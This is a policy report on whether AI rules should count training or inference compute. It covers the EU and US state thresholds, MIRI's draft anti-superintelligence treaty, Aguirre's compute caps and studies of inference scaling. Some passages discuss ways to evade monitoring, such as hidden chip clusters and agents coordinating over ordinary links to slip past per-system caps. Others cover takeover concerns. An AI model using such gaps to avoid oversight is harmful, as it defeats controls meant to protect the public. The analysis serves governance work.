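# Training compute and inference compute: which must AI restrictions cover?

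## What are training compute and inference compute, and why do rules count the first?

Computing power, or "compute", is one of the three technical inputs to modern artificial intelligence, along with data and algorithms. Most laws that single out advanced AI systems do so by counting the compute a developer uses to create a system. Using the system afterwards also takes compute, though far less for any one task, and the laws mostly don't count it.

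### Models, training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them with an input to produce an output. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces an essay or a computer program one token at a time.

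The parameters start as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer's computers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or has it attempt tasks and reinforces whatever worked (reinforcement learning), until it follows instructions instead of just continuing text. Then training stops and the parameters stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference.

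An agent is a model run in a loop by surrounding software, which gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it writes (a web search, a command, an edit to a file), feeds the results back in as more text, and repeats until the task is done. Developers now train models for this use, but running the loop does not change the model's parameters.

Some companies keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Anyone can download, copy and modify a published, or open-weight, model and run it on any hardware with enough memory, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

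### An amount and a speed

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measin total how much arithmetic a chip does, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast it does it. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares the amount of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

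*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Its successor, the H100, is roughly three times as fast, at about 990 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in AI work. People often state the size of a computing cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its speed.

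A rule can set a limit in FLOP, which applies to a piece of work such as one training run, or in FLOP/s, which applies to a machine regardless of what its owner does with it.

### How much arithmetic each takes

Take a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, and call the number of parameters N. For each token, each parameter multiplies one number, and the result goes into a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so running the model costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs the same forward calculation plus a backward one, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and costs about twice as much again, 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N per token, and over D tokens of training data:

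- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token processed

These approximations ignore the extra computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and can matter for an agent with a long history. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those models N should be the number in use.

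Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3.2×10^10) × (1.5×10^13), or about 2.9×10^24 FLOP. A long task in which the finished model reads and writes a million tokens in total takes 2 × (3.2×10^10) × 10^6, or about 6.4×10^16 FLOP. The training takes about 45 million times as much arithmetic as the task.

A single H100 running at full speed would need about 92 years for the training run and about a minute for the task. Both would take longer in practice, because chips rarely reach full speed and writing tokens one after another is especially slow, but the gap between the two figures is about right.

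Total inference compute can exceed training compute once many people use the model. If the model processes T tokens over its lifetime, total inference compute is 2NT, which exceeds 6ND when T is greater than 3D, or three times the number of training tokens. Because N cancels out, this holds for a dense model of any size. In the example, the threshold is 45 trillion tokens, or 45 million of the million-token tasks. A service with 100 million daily users, each accounting for 10,000 tokens a day, would reach it in 45 days. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, cumulative inference compute for widely used systems can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

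So inference uses very little compute per task but can use an enormous amount in total. Training and inference also differ in where they happen. A large training run usually occupies one supercomputer for weeks or months. Inference is easy to split up, because each copy of the model can run on separate, unconnected hardware.

### Which laws use a training threshold

A training compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the main laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed this threshold as in force in September 2026.

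The first rule of this type in the United States was a federal one, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on entering office. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The order also set a threshold of the other kind, requiring companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed. As Heim and Koessler note, that requirement applied to companies that merely possessed the hardware, which an owner could use to run models as well as to train them.

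States have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. Among other changes, they excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

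New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor's office announced on 10 November that a registration portal for large developers had opened, in the release *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (SUNY, 2026).

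Illinois followed in July with a law very similar in scope to the other two, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect the same day as New York's and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

Crossing one of the state thresholds does not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. DLA Piper describes all three laws as focused on transparency and reporting, with little direct restriction on development or deployment. California may go further. On 18 November the state published recommendations, not yet law, for mandatory standards covering all AI developers, power to order an emergency shutdown, and authority to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Even under the existing statute, *Trust but Verify* (Singer,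 Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the design choices California still faces.

Ansari describes the EU, US and UK instruments as "silent" on inference, which is slightly too strong for the US state laws that Ansari's comparison leaves out. New York, for example, will require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model. But this duty depends on training compute, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the New York law however many copies are running and whatever they are doing. That threshold is about 35 times the training compute of the 32-billion-parameter model in the example, and the European threshold is about 3.5 times.

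### Why regulators chose training compute

Rules use training compute as a stand-in for danger because developers can estimate it before training a model. The formula 6ND requires only the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D), both of which the developer chooses in advance, so a company can know months ahead whether a planned model will cross a threshold. Measuring danger directly would be better, but nobody can do that before a model exists, and testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is slow and uncertain.

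Training compute also helps predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which the error in a model's predictions falls as training compute rises, provided the compute is used well. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic before performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Such jumps are an argument for examining every very large model closely, since its developer may not know in advance what the model will be able to do.

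Outsiders can also check training compute. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and Heim and Koessler argue that it could verify a developer's compute use without exposing proprietary details. There is no standard method for measuring training compute, but they consider this tolerable because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, far more than small differences in method would change the result.

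Heim and Koessler also proposed counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, and other companies often fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The EU and New York both chose to count fine-tuning. That now looks like the better choice, because those percentages date from 2024, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training budgets. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

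Training at this scale also takes hardware that few organisations can afford. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to perform 10^26 operations, so a high threshold does not affect universities, small companies and hobbyists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the broader case for governing AI through its hardware. Large-scale computing is detectable, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can deny someone physical chips far more easily than data, algorithms or a trained model. It is also easy to quantify, and a small number of companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

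The AI researcher Sara Hooker has argued that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold will soon be out of date. By one estimate, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 6×10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism and defend the threshold only as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination and that regulators must keep updating. They also concede that some low-compute models could be seriously dangerous. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) similarly finds that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

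Training compute seems hard to improve on as a filter for disclosure rules, but most of its advantages come from scale. A cluster of thousands of chips is expensive and easy to notice, unlike a single machine running a downloaded model. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance, partly to protect privacy.

### What a training limit leaves open

Some proposals would go well beyond disclosure. A tool-AI regime is a set of restrictions meant to allow useful, limited systems, such as one that translates documents or reads medical scans, while preventing general systems that pursue goals on their own. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have each drafted restrictions on advanced AI that rely heavily on compute limits.

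A training limit controls which models get made, but it does not directly restrict what people do with a model that already exists, and the same model can be used as a tool or as an agent. If someone asks the 32-billion-parameter model a question and the exchange runs to 500 tokens, that takes about 3×10^13 FLOP. Someone else could put the same model in a loop with a web browser and a command line, and leave the system to work towards a goal for a million tokens. The second use takes 2,000 times as much inference compute and some extra software, but no further training.

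If the model is open-weight, the second person may not need anyone's permission. Policymakers designing a regime meant to prevent autonomous agents must then decide on its coverage, the share of relevant computing hardware that regulators can monitor and control. They must decide whether it is enough to monitor the few clusters large enough to train a frontier model, or whether the regime must also cover the much larger number of machines that can run one.

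## What do the main proposals to limit AI cover?

MIRI's draft proposal would cover clusters as small as 17 data-centre chips, but it would let people keep running any model that already exists. Aguirre would limit running speed directly, with a cap that would take about 100,000 such chips to reach.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

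The draft centers on limits to training compute. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance, with all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing at the site. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body can pause the run if the model starts to look dangerous. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, though the technical body may grant exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

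The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones, and those thresholds only trigger duties such as testing and reporting. It would rule out training the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 2.9×10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, and two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the limit. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. It calls this choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train one with the methods that exist when the agreement starts.

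Models that exist before the agreement would fall under separate rules. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them open-weight. People could keep using existing models and train them further, but this training would count as post-training and be illegal above 10^23 FLOP. At 6N FLOP per token, that limit would allow about 520 billion tokens of extra training for the 32-billion-parameter model, with inspectors' approval needed after the first 52 billion.

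### Why the line is at 16 chips

A limit on total computation, measured in FLOP, is hard to enforce on unmonitored hardware. The draft therefore also limits computing speed, measured in FLOP/s, so that a forbidden training run on such hardware would take impractically long.

The limit applies to any "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (faster than an internet connection outside a data centre), or if someone has networked them to work on the same job. Two servers with eight H100s each don't exceed the threshold, but three in the same building do. A chip's rating is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so a chip that runs twice as fast on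 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same rating either way.

Chips count toward the threshold if someone could use them for AI, even if they were designed for something else. A large enough collection of gaming cards could therefore qualify. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the threshold is equal to about 50 to 160 ordinary PCs.

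Governments would have 120 days to find all covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities open to inspection. They would then update a register of the chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Splitting a cluster to fall below the coverage threshold, or rotating chips between sites, would break the agreement.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for choosing 16, starting with how long training would take. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and that they achieve half of their theoretical maximum, which halves it again. Sixteen chips then deliver about 1.58×10^16 FLOP/s:

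- reaching 10^22 FLOP takes 10^22 ÷ (1.58×10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- reaching 10^24 FLOP takes 100 times as long, or two years

Someone with exempt hardware could reach the reporting threshold in a week but would need to run the machines for two years to reach the prohibited level. Sixteen H100s sold for about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed that amount by accident with a few old games consoles. MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

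The last reason is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably manageable. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A threshold of 16 chips is therefore lower than governments could confidently enforce, and MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

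This weakens the two-year figure, which holds only for people who stay within the limit. By the same arithmetic, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. The draft relies on sales records, whistleblowers, police investigations and intelligence agencies to find such clusters, but governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to track sales of loose chips. The November draft also mentions that the limit of 16 might have to drop to 8. According to a note in an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe.

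### Running existing models

The draft is much more permissive about inference. Owners of declared clusters could keep running existing models, including commercial services such as current versions of ChatGPT, while monitors checked that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. If the monitors couldn't confirm this, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Large-scale inference would therefore at least happen on hardware the authorities know about.

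Inference on smaller hardware would not be covered. Chips below the threshold could stay where they are, as long as nobody combined them into a covered cluster or trained a prohibited model on them. Other uses are left open. At full speed, an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could finish the million-token task from the earlier example in about four seconds. Even at a tenth of that speed, it could finish about 2,000 such tasks a day.

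Scher and colleagues write that once a model's weights are open, it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them", though it is feasible to prevent large modifications. In the later version of the paper, presented at a conference in 2026, they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and add that doing so would be wrong even if it worked.

The draft also doesn't forbid agents, unlike a regime built around tool AI. It tries to keep models from becoming too capable, and a model within its limits may run in a loop with whatever tools its user gives it. The draft is less clear about whether people could build a better agent from an old model by improving the software around it. One definition excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, from the "methods used to create frontier models". But the commentary on the research ban includes advances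 in inference algorithms among the things the ban would need to cover.

This leniency depends on a judgement by Scher and colleagues that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. Monitors could therefore concentrate on whether anyone was creating a new model, which is much easier to check than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control inference as well as training, using more invasive measures. They say the same of a model that could do a large part of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for restrictions on hardware.

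The date the agreement takes effect therefore matters more than any number in it. Suppose a developer is about to train an open-weight model that could cause a catastrophe when run. If the agreement takes effect before training starts, the ban can prevent the model from being created. If it takes effect after the release, the model counts as an existing one, copies are already on exempt hardware, and, according to the proposal itself, nobody can stop people from using them. Cutting the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP at that point would not affect those copies. Governments have more room to act late if the developer has kept the model on its own servers, because the hardware is in declared clusters and they could order the operator to shut the model down, provided nobody has stolen the parameters.

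In November 2025, MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years, a period that has now begun. In the same post, MIRI called it plausible that AI systems could do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years, and noted that companies could no longer rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. The assessment that existing models are safe enough to keep running was made in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

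The May 2026 summary and the 2026 conference paper keep the same thresholds, and MIRI listed no newer draft on its technical governance blog in late November 2026. MIRI did publish *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by one of its research fellows, Ruiloba Portilla (2026). Inference scaling means getting better results from a model by letting it compute for longer on each task. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training thresholds are still useful, but that regulators should allow for what extra inference can add when setting them.

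### Aguirre's caps on training and speed

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A system that answers expert questions in every field but takes no actions is general and intelligent but passive. Aguirre wants people to build tool AI such as these, under conditions that become stricter as a system gains more of the three properties. He would keep what he calls "the Gates" closed, prohibiting systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts.

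The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a model runs. Companies would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The cap on total compute is meant to limit how powerful a system can become, and the cap on speed is meant to limit how fast it can act. Aguirre compares the problem of speed to that of a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than he does, so that he could not keep up with what they were doing even if they were loyal.

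The 10^27 FLOP cap in Aguirre's March 2025 essay was higher than the compute used to train any model at the time, so it would not have affected existing systems. But the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year and would soon have exceeded it. MIRI's lower limit would have made it illegal to repeat dozens of training runs that companies had already completed.

Aguirre's way of counting is also stricter than the usual one. The essay's *Appendixes* define a "compute causal graph" for each output, which contains every computation where a different result could have changed the output. That includes running the model, training it and preparing the data. If some of the data came from another AI model, the computation behind that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. Attempts that a human looked at and threw away don't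 count.

This makes a big difference for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model had learned from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The usual formula, 6ND, gives 2.9×10^24 FLOP for the smaller model. Aguirre would add the larger model's training, for a total of about 1.03×10^26 FLOP, or 35 times as much. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's own parameters, so the larger model's training would not count.

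Aguirre's method gives a better idea of how much computation contributed to a model's abilities, but it requires knowing where all the training data came from. That is difficult when developers collect text from the web, which already contains a lot of AI writing. Aguirre proposes starting with good-faith estimates and moving later to records with cryptographic proof.

Inference also counts towards the total, but a single task adds almost nothing to the compute used in training, so only the speed cap can meaningfully restrict running a model. That cap applies to what Aguirre calls the inference compute rate, which is the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time since the previous one. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on.

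Aguirre concedes that compute caps alone, unless they are quite low, probably won't prevent general AI systems powerful enough to disrupt society. For those systems he proposes licensing and strict liability, which makes a company responsible for harm its system causes even if the company wasn't careless. The licensing rules depend on what a model can do, and they apply to open-weight models too. He writes that regulators should assume users will remove any safeguard they can.

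The liability rules are looser for small systems. A developer could avoid strict liability by staying below compute thresholds at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running speed. The 32-billion-parameter model, trained on human-written data and running on 16 H100s, could be far below both, however autonomous its user made it. Strict liability would also fall on those who create, provide or host a model and not on end users, so the liability of someone running a downloaded model at home is unclear. Under this scheme, the main chance to control a small agent is when a developer seeks permission to release the model.

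### The limits in one unit

Dividing each speed limit by 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s, the speed of one H100, puts the two proposals on the same scale.

| Limit | Speed in FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI: owner must declare the cluster and accept monitoring | above 1.6×10^16 | 16 |
| Aguirre: company must report, and closer verification of the hardware begins | 10^18 | about 1,000 |
| Aguirre: maximum running speed | 10^20 | about 101,000 |

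Aguirre's trigger for closer verification is about 63 times MIRI's line, and his speed cap is about 6,300 times that line. These ratios are approximate because Aguirre leaves the exact counting method to a standards body. Keep the Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but the B200 figure holds only if those chips use a number format much less precise than 16-bit.

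A cluster just below Aguirre's trigger could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI would ban training, in less than 12 days. Aguirre accepts this gap between the limits because the caps are meant only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and because a high limit would require the cooperation of only a few large companies and go unnoticed by most owners of computers. MIRI wants to hold all new training below the level of the best existing models, so it has to look for clusters small enough to fit in a university department.

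The two proposals also differ on what counts as one system. Aguirre's speed cap applies to a single AI system, which may consist of several connected models and other software. If 200,000 people each ran the 32-billion-parameter model as an agent on one H100, their combined speed would be about twice the cap, but each agent would use only about a hundred-thousandth of it. If the agents acted on each other's messages, the causal graph would connect them, and a regulator could argue that they were one system exceeding the cap. The regulator would have trouble detecting this, because agents can exchange text over an ordinary internet connection, and Keep the Future Human reserves closer verification for clusters with high-speed connections between chips.

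MIRI's definition deals with cooperating agents more directly. It counts chips networked to work together as one cluster wherever they are, so a group of agents sharing a job across more than 16 H100s would have to run in a declared facility. Agents working separately, or a single agent on one machine, would not.

Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware improves, because a fixed speed limit will apply to smaller and smaller clusters and might eventually apply to individual chips. He would let an international agency adjust the caps. The web edition of the essay still gives the original numbers.

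## How far can extra inference replace training compute?

Published estimates suggest that a model can match one trained with 10 times as much compute if it uses 10 to 100 times as much inference compute on each task. This works best on problems whose answers software can check. Extra inference eventually stops helping, at a point that varies by model and task.

### Ways to spend more on one task

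A finished model can use more compute on a task by processing more tokens. The most familiar way is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps become part of the text it reads, so it can build on them, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made this method prominent. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that 100 times as much inference raised o1's score on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, from around 20% to around 80%.

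A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a chance above 99% in 500. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. The correct attempt also has to be picked out from the rest. Tests can do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for mathematics, but for a business plan the best available judge may be another model.

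Search falls between the two. Software explores several partial solutions, drops the unpromising ones and continues from the rest, as chess programs have done for decades.

An agent can combine all of these methods and also take in information from outside the model, such as an error message. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared the methods on 15 hard coding tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It reports that with a budget of 5,000 tokens, longer reasoning alone solved 73% of the tasks, choosing the best of several attempts solved 78%, and a loop in which the model revised its code after feedback solved 93%. With only 1,000 tokens, the loop solved 58%, compared with 80% for the best of several attempts, presumably because it had no tokens left to revise its code.

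### Ord's rule of thumb

Researchers measured the trade-off in games before language models could reason at length. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, so Jones could make a player stronger either by training the network longer or by letting the trained network search more positions before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, a player with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

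Jones was surprised that inference compute could so easily substitute for training compute. His eventual explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI made a broader estimate. As Ruiloba Portilla summarises it, a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference.

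The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this could mean for regulation in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord's essay gives a rule of thumb for converting extra inference into an equivalent amount of training:

- effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow, is given 10,000 times as much inference (four orders of magnitude), the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should then perform like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6×10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. Either way, a model at a tenth of the European threshold would perform like one well above the American thresholds. The 0.7 falls within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord takes from the earlier estimates and is not a new measurement.

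For anyone who needs only a few good results, extra inference takes far less compute than training a stronger model. On the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, a million-token task takes 6.4×10^16 FLOP. Ten thousand times as much is 6.4×10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s at full speed would finish in about 11 hours. A training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 1.6 million times as much compute as that. A company with millions of customers would do better to train a stronger model than to pay for the extra inference on every task, but someone who wants help with one attack would need it for only a few tasks.

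However, the size of the multiplier depends on the baseline. For a 500-token answer, 10,000 times as much inference is 5 million tokens, which is now a normal budget for testing an agent. For a million-token task, it is 10 billion tokens, far more than most tests have used. Scores for today's agents therefore already include much of the gain that Ord described, and applying the full multiplier to them would count that part of the gain twice.

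According to Ord's essay, the main limit is that the gains from extra inference plateau. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it. But developers were quickly increasing how much a model could use. OpenAI had already shown a version of its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

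By October 2025 Ord had softened the conclusion. In the February essay, Ord describes inference scaling as "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds, but in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) writes only that it would "complicate" the strategy. Ord keeps the example with 10^24 FLOP in the later version but adds that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because heavily trained models can use extra inference too and the most capable models will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute. Ord also warns there that more models could become good enough to help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, since that person needs high performance on only a few tasks.

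### A test on public benchmark data

In a study for MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla tested how well extra inference can replace training compute in language models. The study combined benchmark results from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. The main analysis used four benchmarks: AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band, then repeated this for models with different amounts of training compute.

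Scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened for models from every half-year. Later models scored higher for the same number of tokens. On AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, their scores also kept rising up to larger token budgets, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no steady trend.

Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Some of that advantage may have come from better training methods, because the models compared came from different companies and dates.

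To measure the trade-off, the study compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark, and models trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a factor of about 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

| Estimate | Extra inference that makes up for a tenfold cut in training | Orders of magnitude of training replaced by one of inference |
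|---|---|---|
| Hex, 2021 | 15 times | 0.85 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 10 to 100 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Ord's rule, 2025 | about 27 times | 0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, 2026, as stated | 25 times | 0.71 |
| GPQA Diamond, 2026, from the token counts | 14.4 times | 0.86 |

The corrected figure is worse for thresholds. At that rate, 10,000 times as much inference would bring a model trained with 10^24 FLOP up to the level of one trained with about 3×10^27, beyond even Ord's example, if the gains continued that far. Ruiloba Portilla's reassuring conclusion therefore depends on the gains reaching a plateau, not on the rate at which inference substitutes for training compute.

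The extra inference is also measured in tokens, and a larger model usually needs more FLOP for each token. If developers split extra training compute evenly between a bigger model and more data, in line with the standard scaling laws, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters (the square root of ten) and needs about 3.2 times as many FLOP per token. The smaller model's 14.4 times as many tokens would then use only 4.5 times as many FLOP. Real models often differ less in size than this, which would bring the FLOP figure closer to ten. Measured in FLOP, the extra inference the smaller model needs may therefore be a smaller multiple than either token figure.

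A comparison of two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, controls for more of the differences between models. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more.

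Extra inference helped the smaller model catch up on some of the easier benchmarks, but the model fell further behind on harder ones. The study's policy discussion states that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks, but these results suggest the opposite. Each result is based on only two settings per model, low and high reasoning effort.

The study has other limits, most of which Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Few public runs are left to compare once they are divided by date, training compute and number of tokens. The training compute of most closed models is estimated, and the estimates are uncertain enough to change the exchange rate. The benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics, and the 1.4 figure comes from one score on one of them. The study also leaves out repeated attempts, one of the main ways to use extra inference.

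### Why the gains run out

Repeated attempts are the subject of Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They count both sides of the trade in FLOP and extend the usual scaling law to include the number of attempts, k:

- error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to data. Error here means the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt is right, averaged over the problems.

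Increasing the number of attempts, k, shrinks only the last term. The error from having too few parameters or too little training data remains, so the total error levels off. Likewise, longer training does not reduce the error from making too few attempts. Epoch AI also finds that training and inference compute can be traded for each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

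Roberts and colleagues also found that a developer who expects heavy sampling should train a smaller model on more data. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. The same compute could train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. The smaller model might be worse on a single attempt, but it could make nine attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one. Both training runs count equally toward a training compute threshold. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formula to models with fewer than a billion parameters, on simple tasks, so it is a better guide to the general pattern of the tradeoff than to the numbers for large models.

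### What newer models gain

Researchers have since tested larger models more broadly, often at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. They raised the token budgets, had the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

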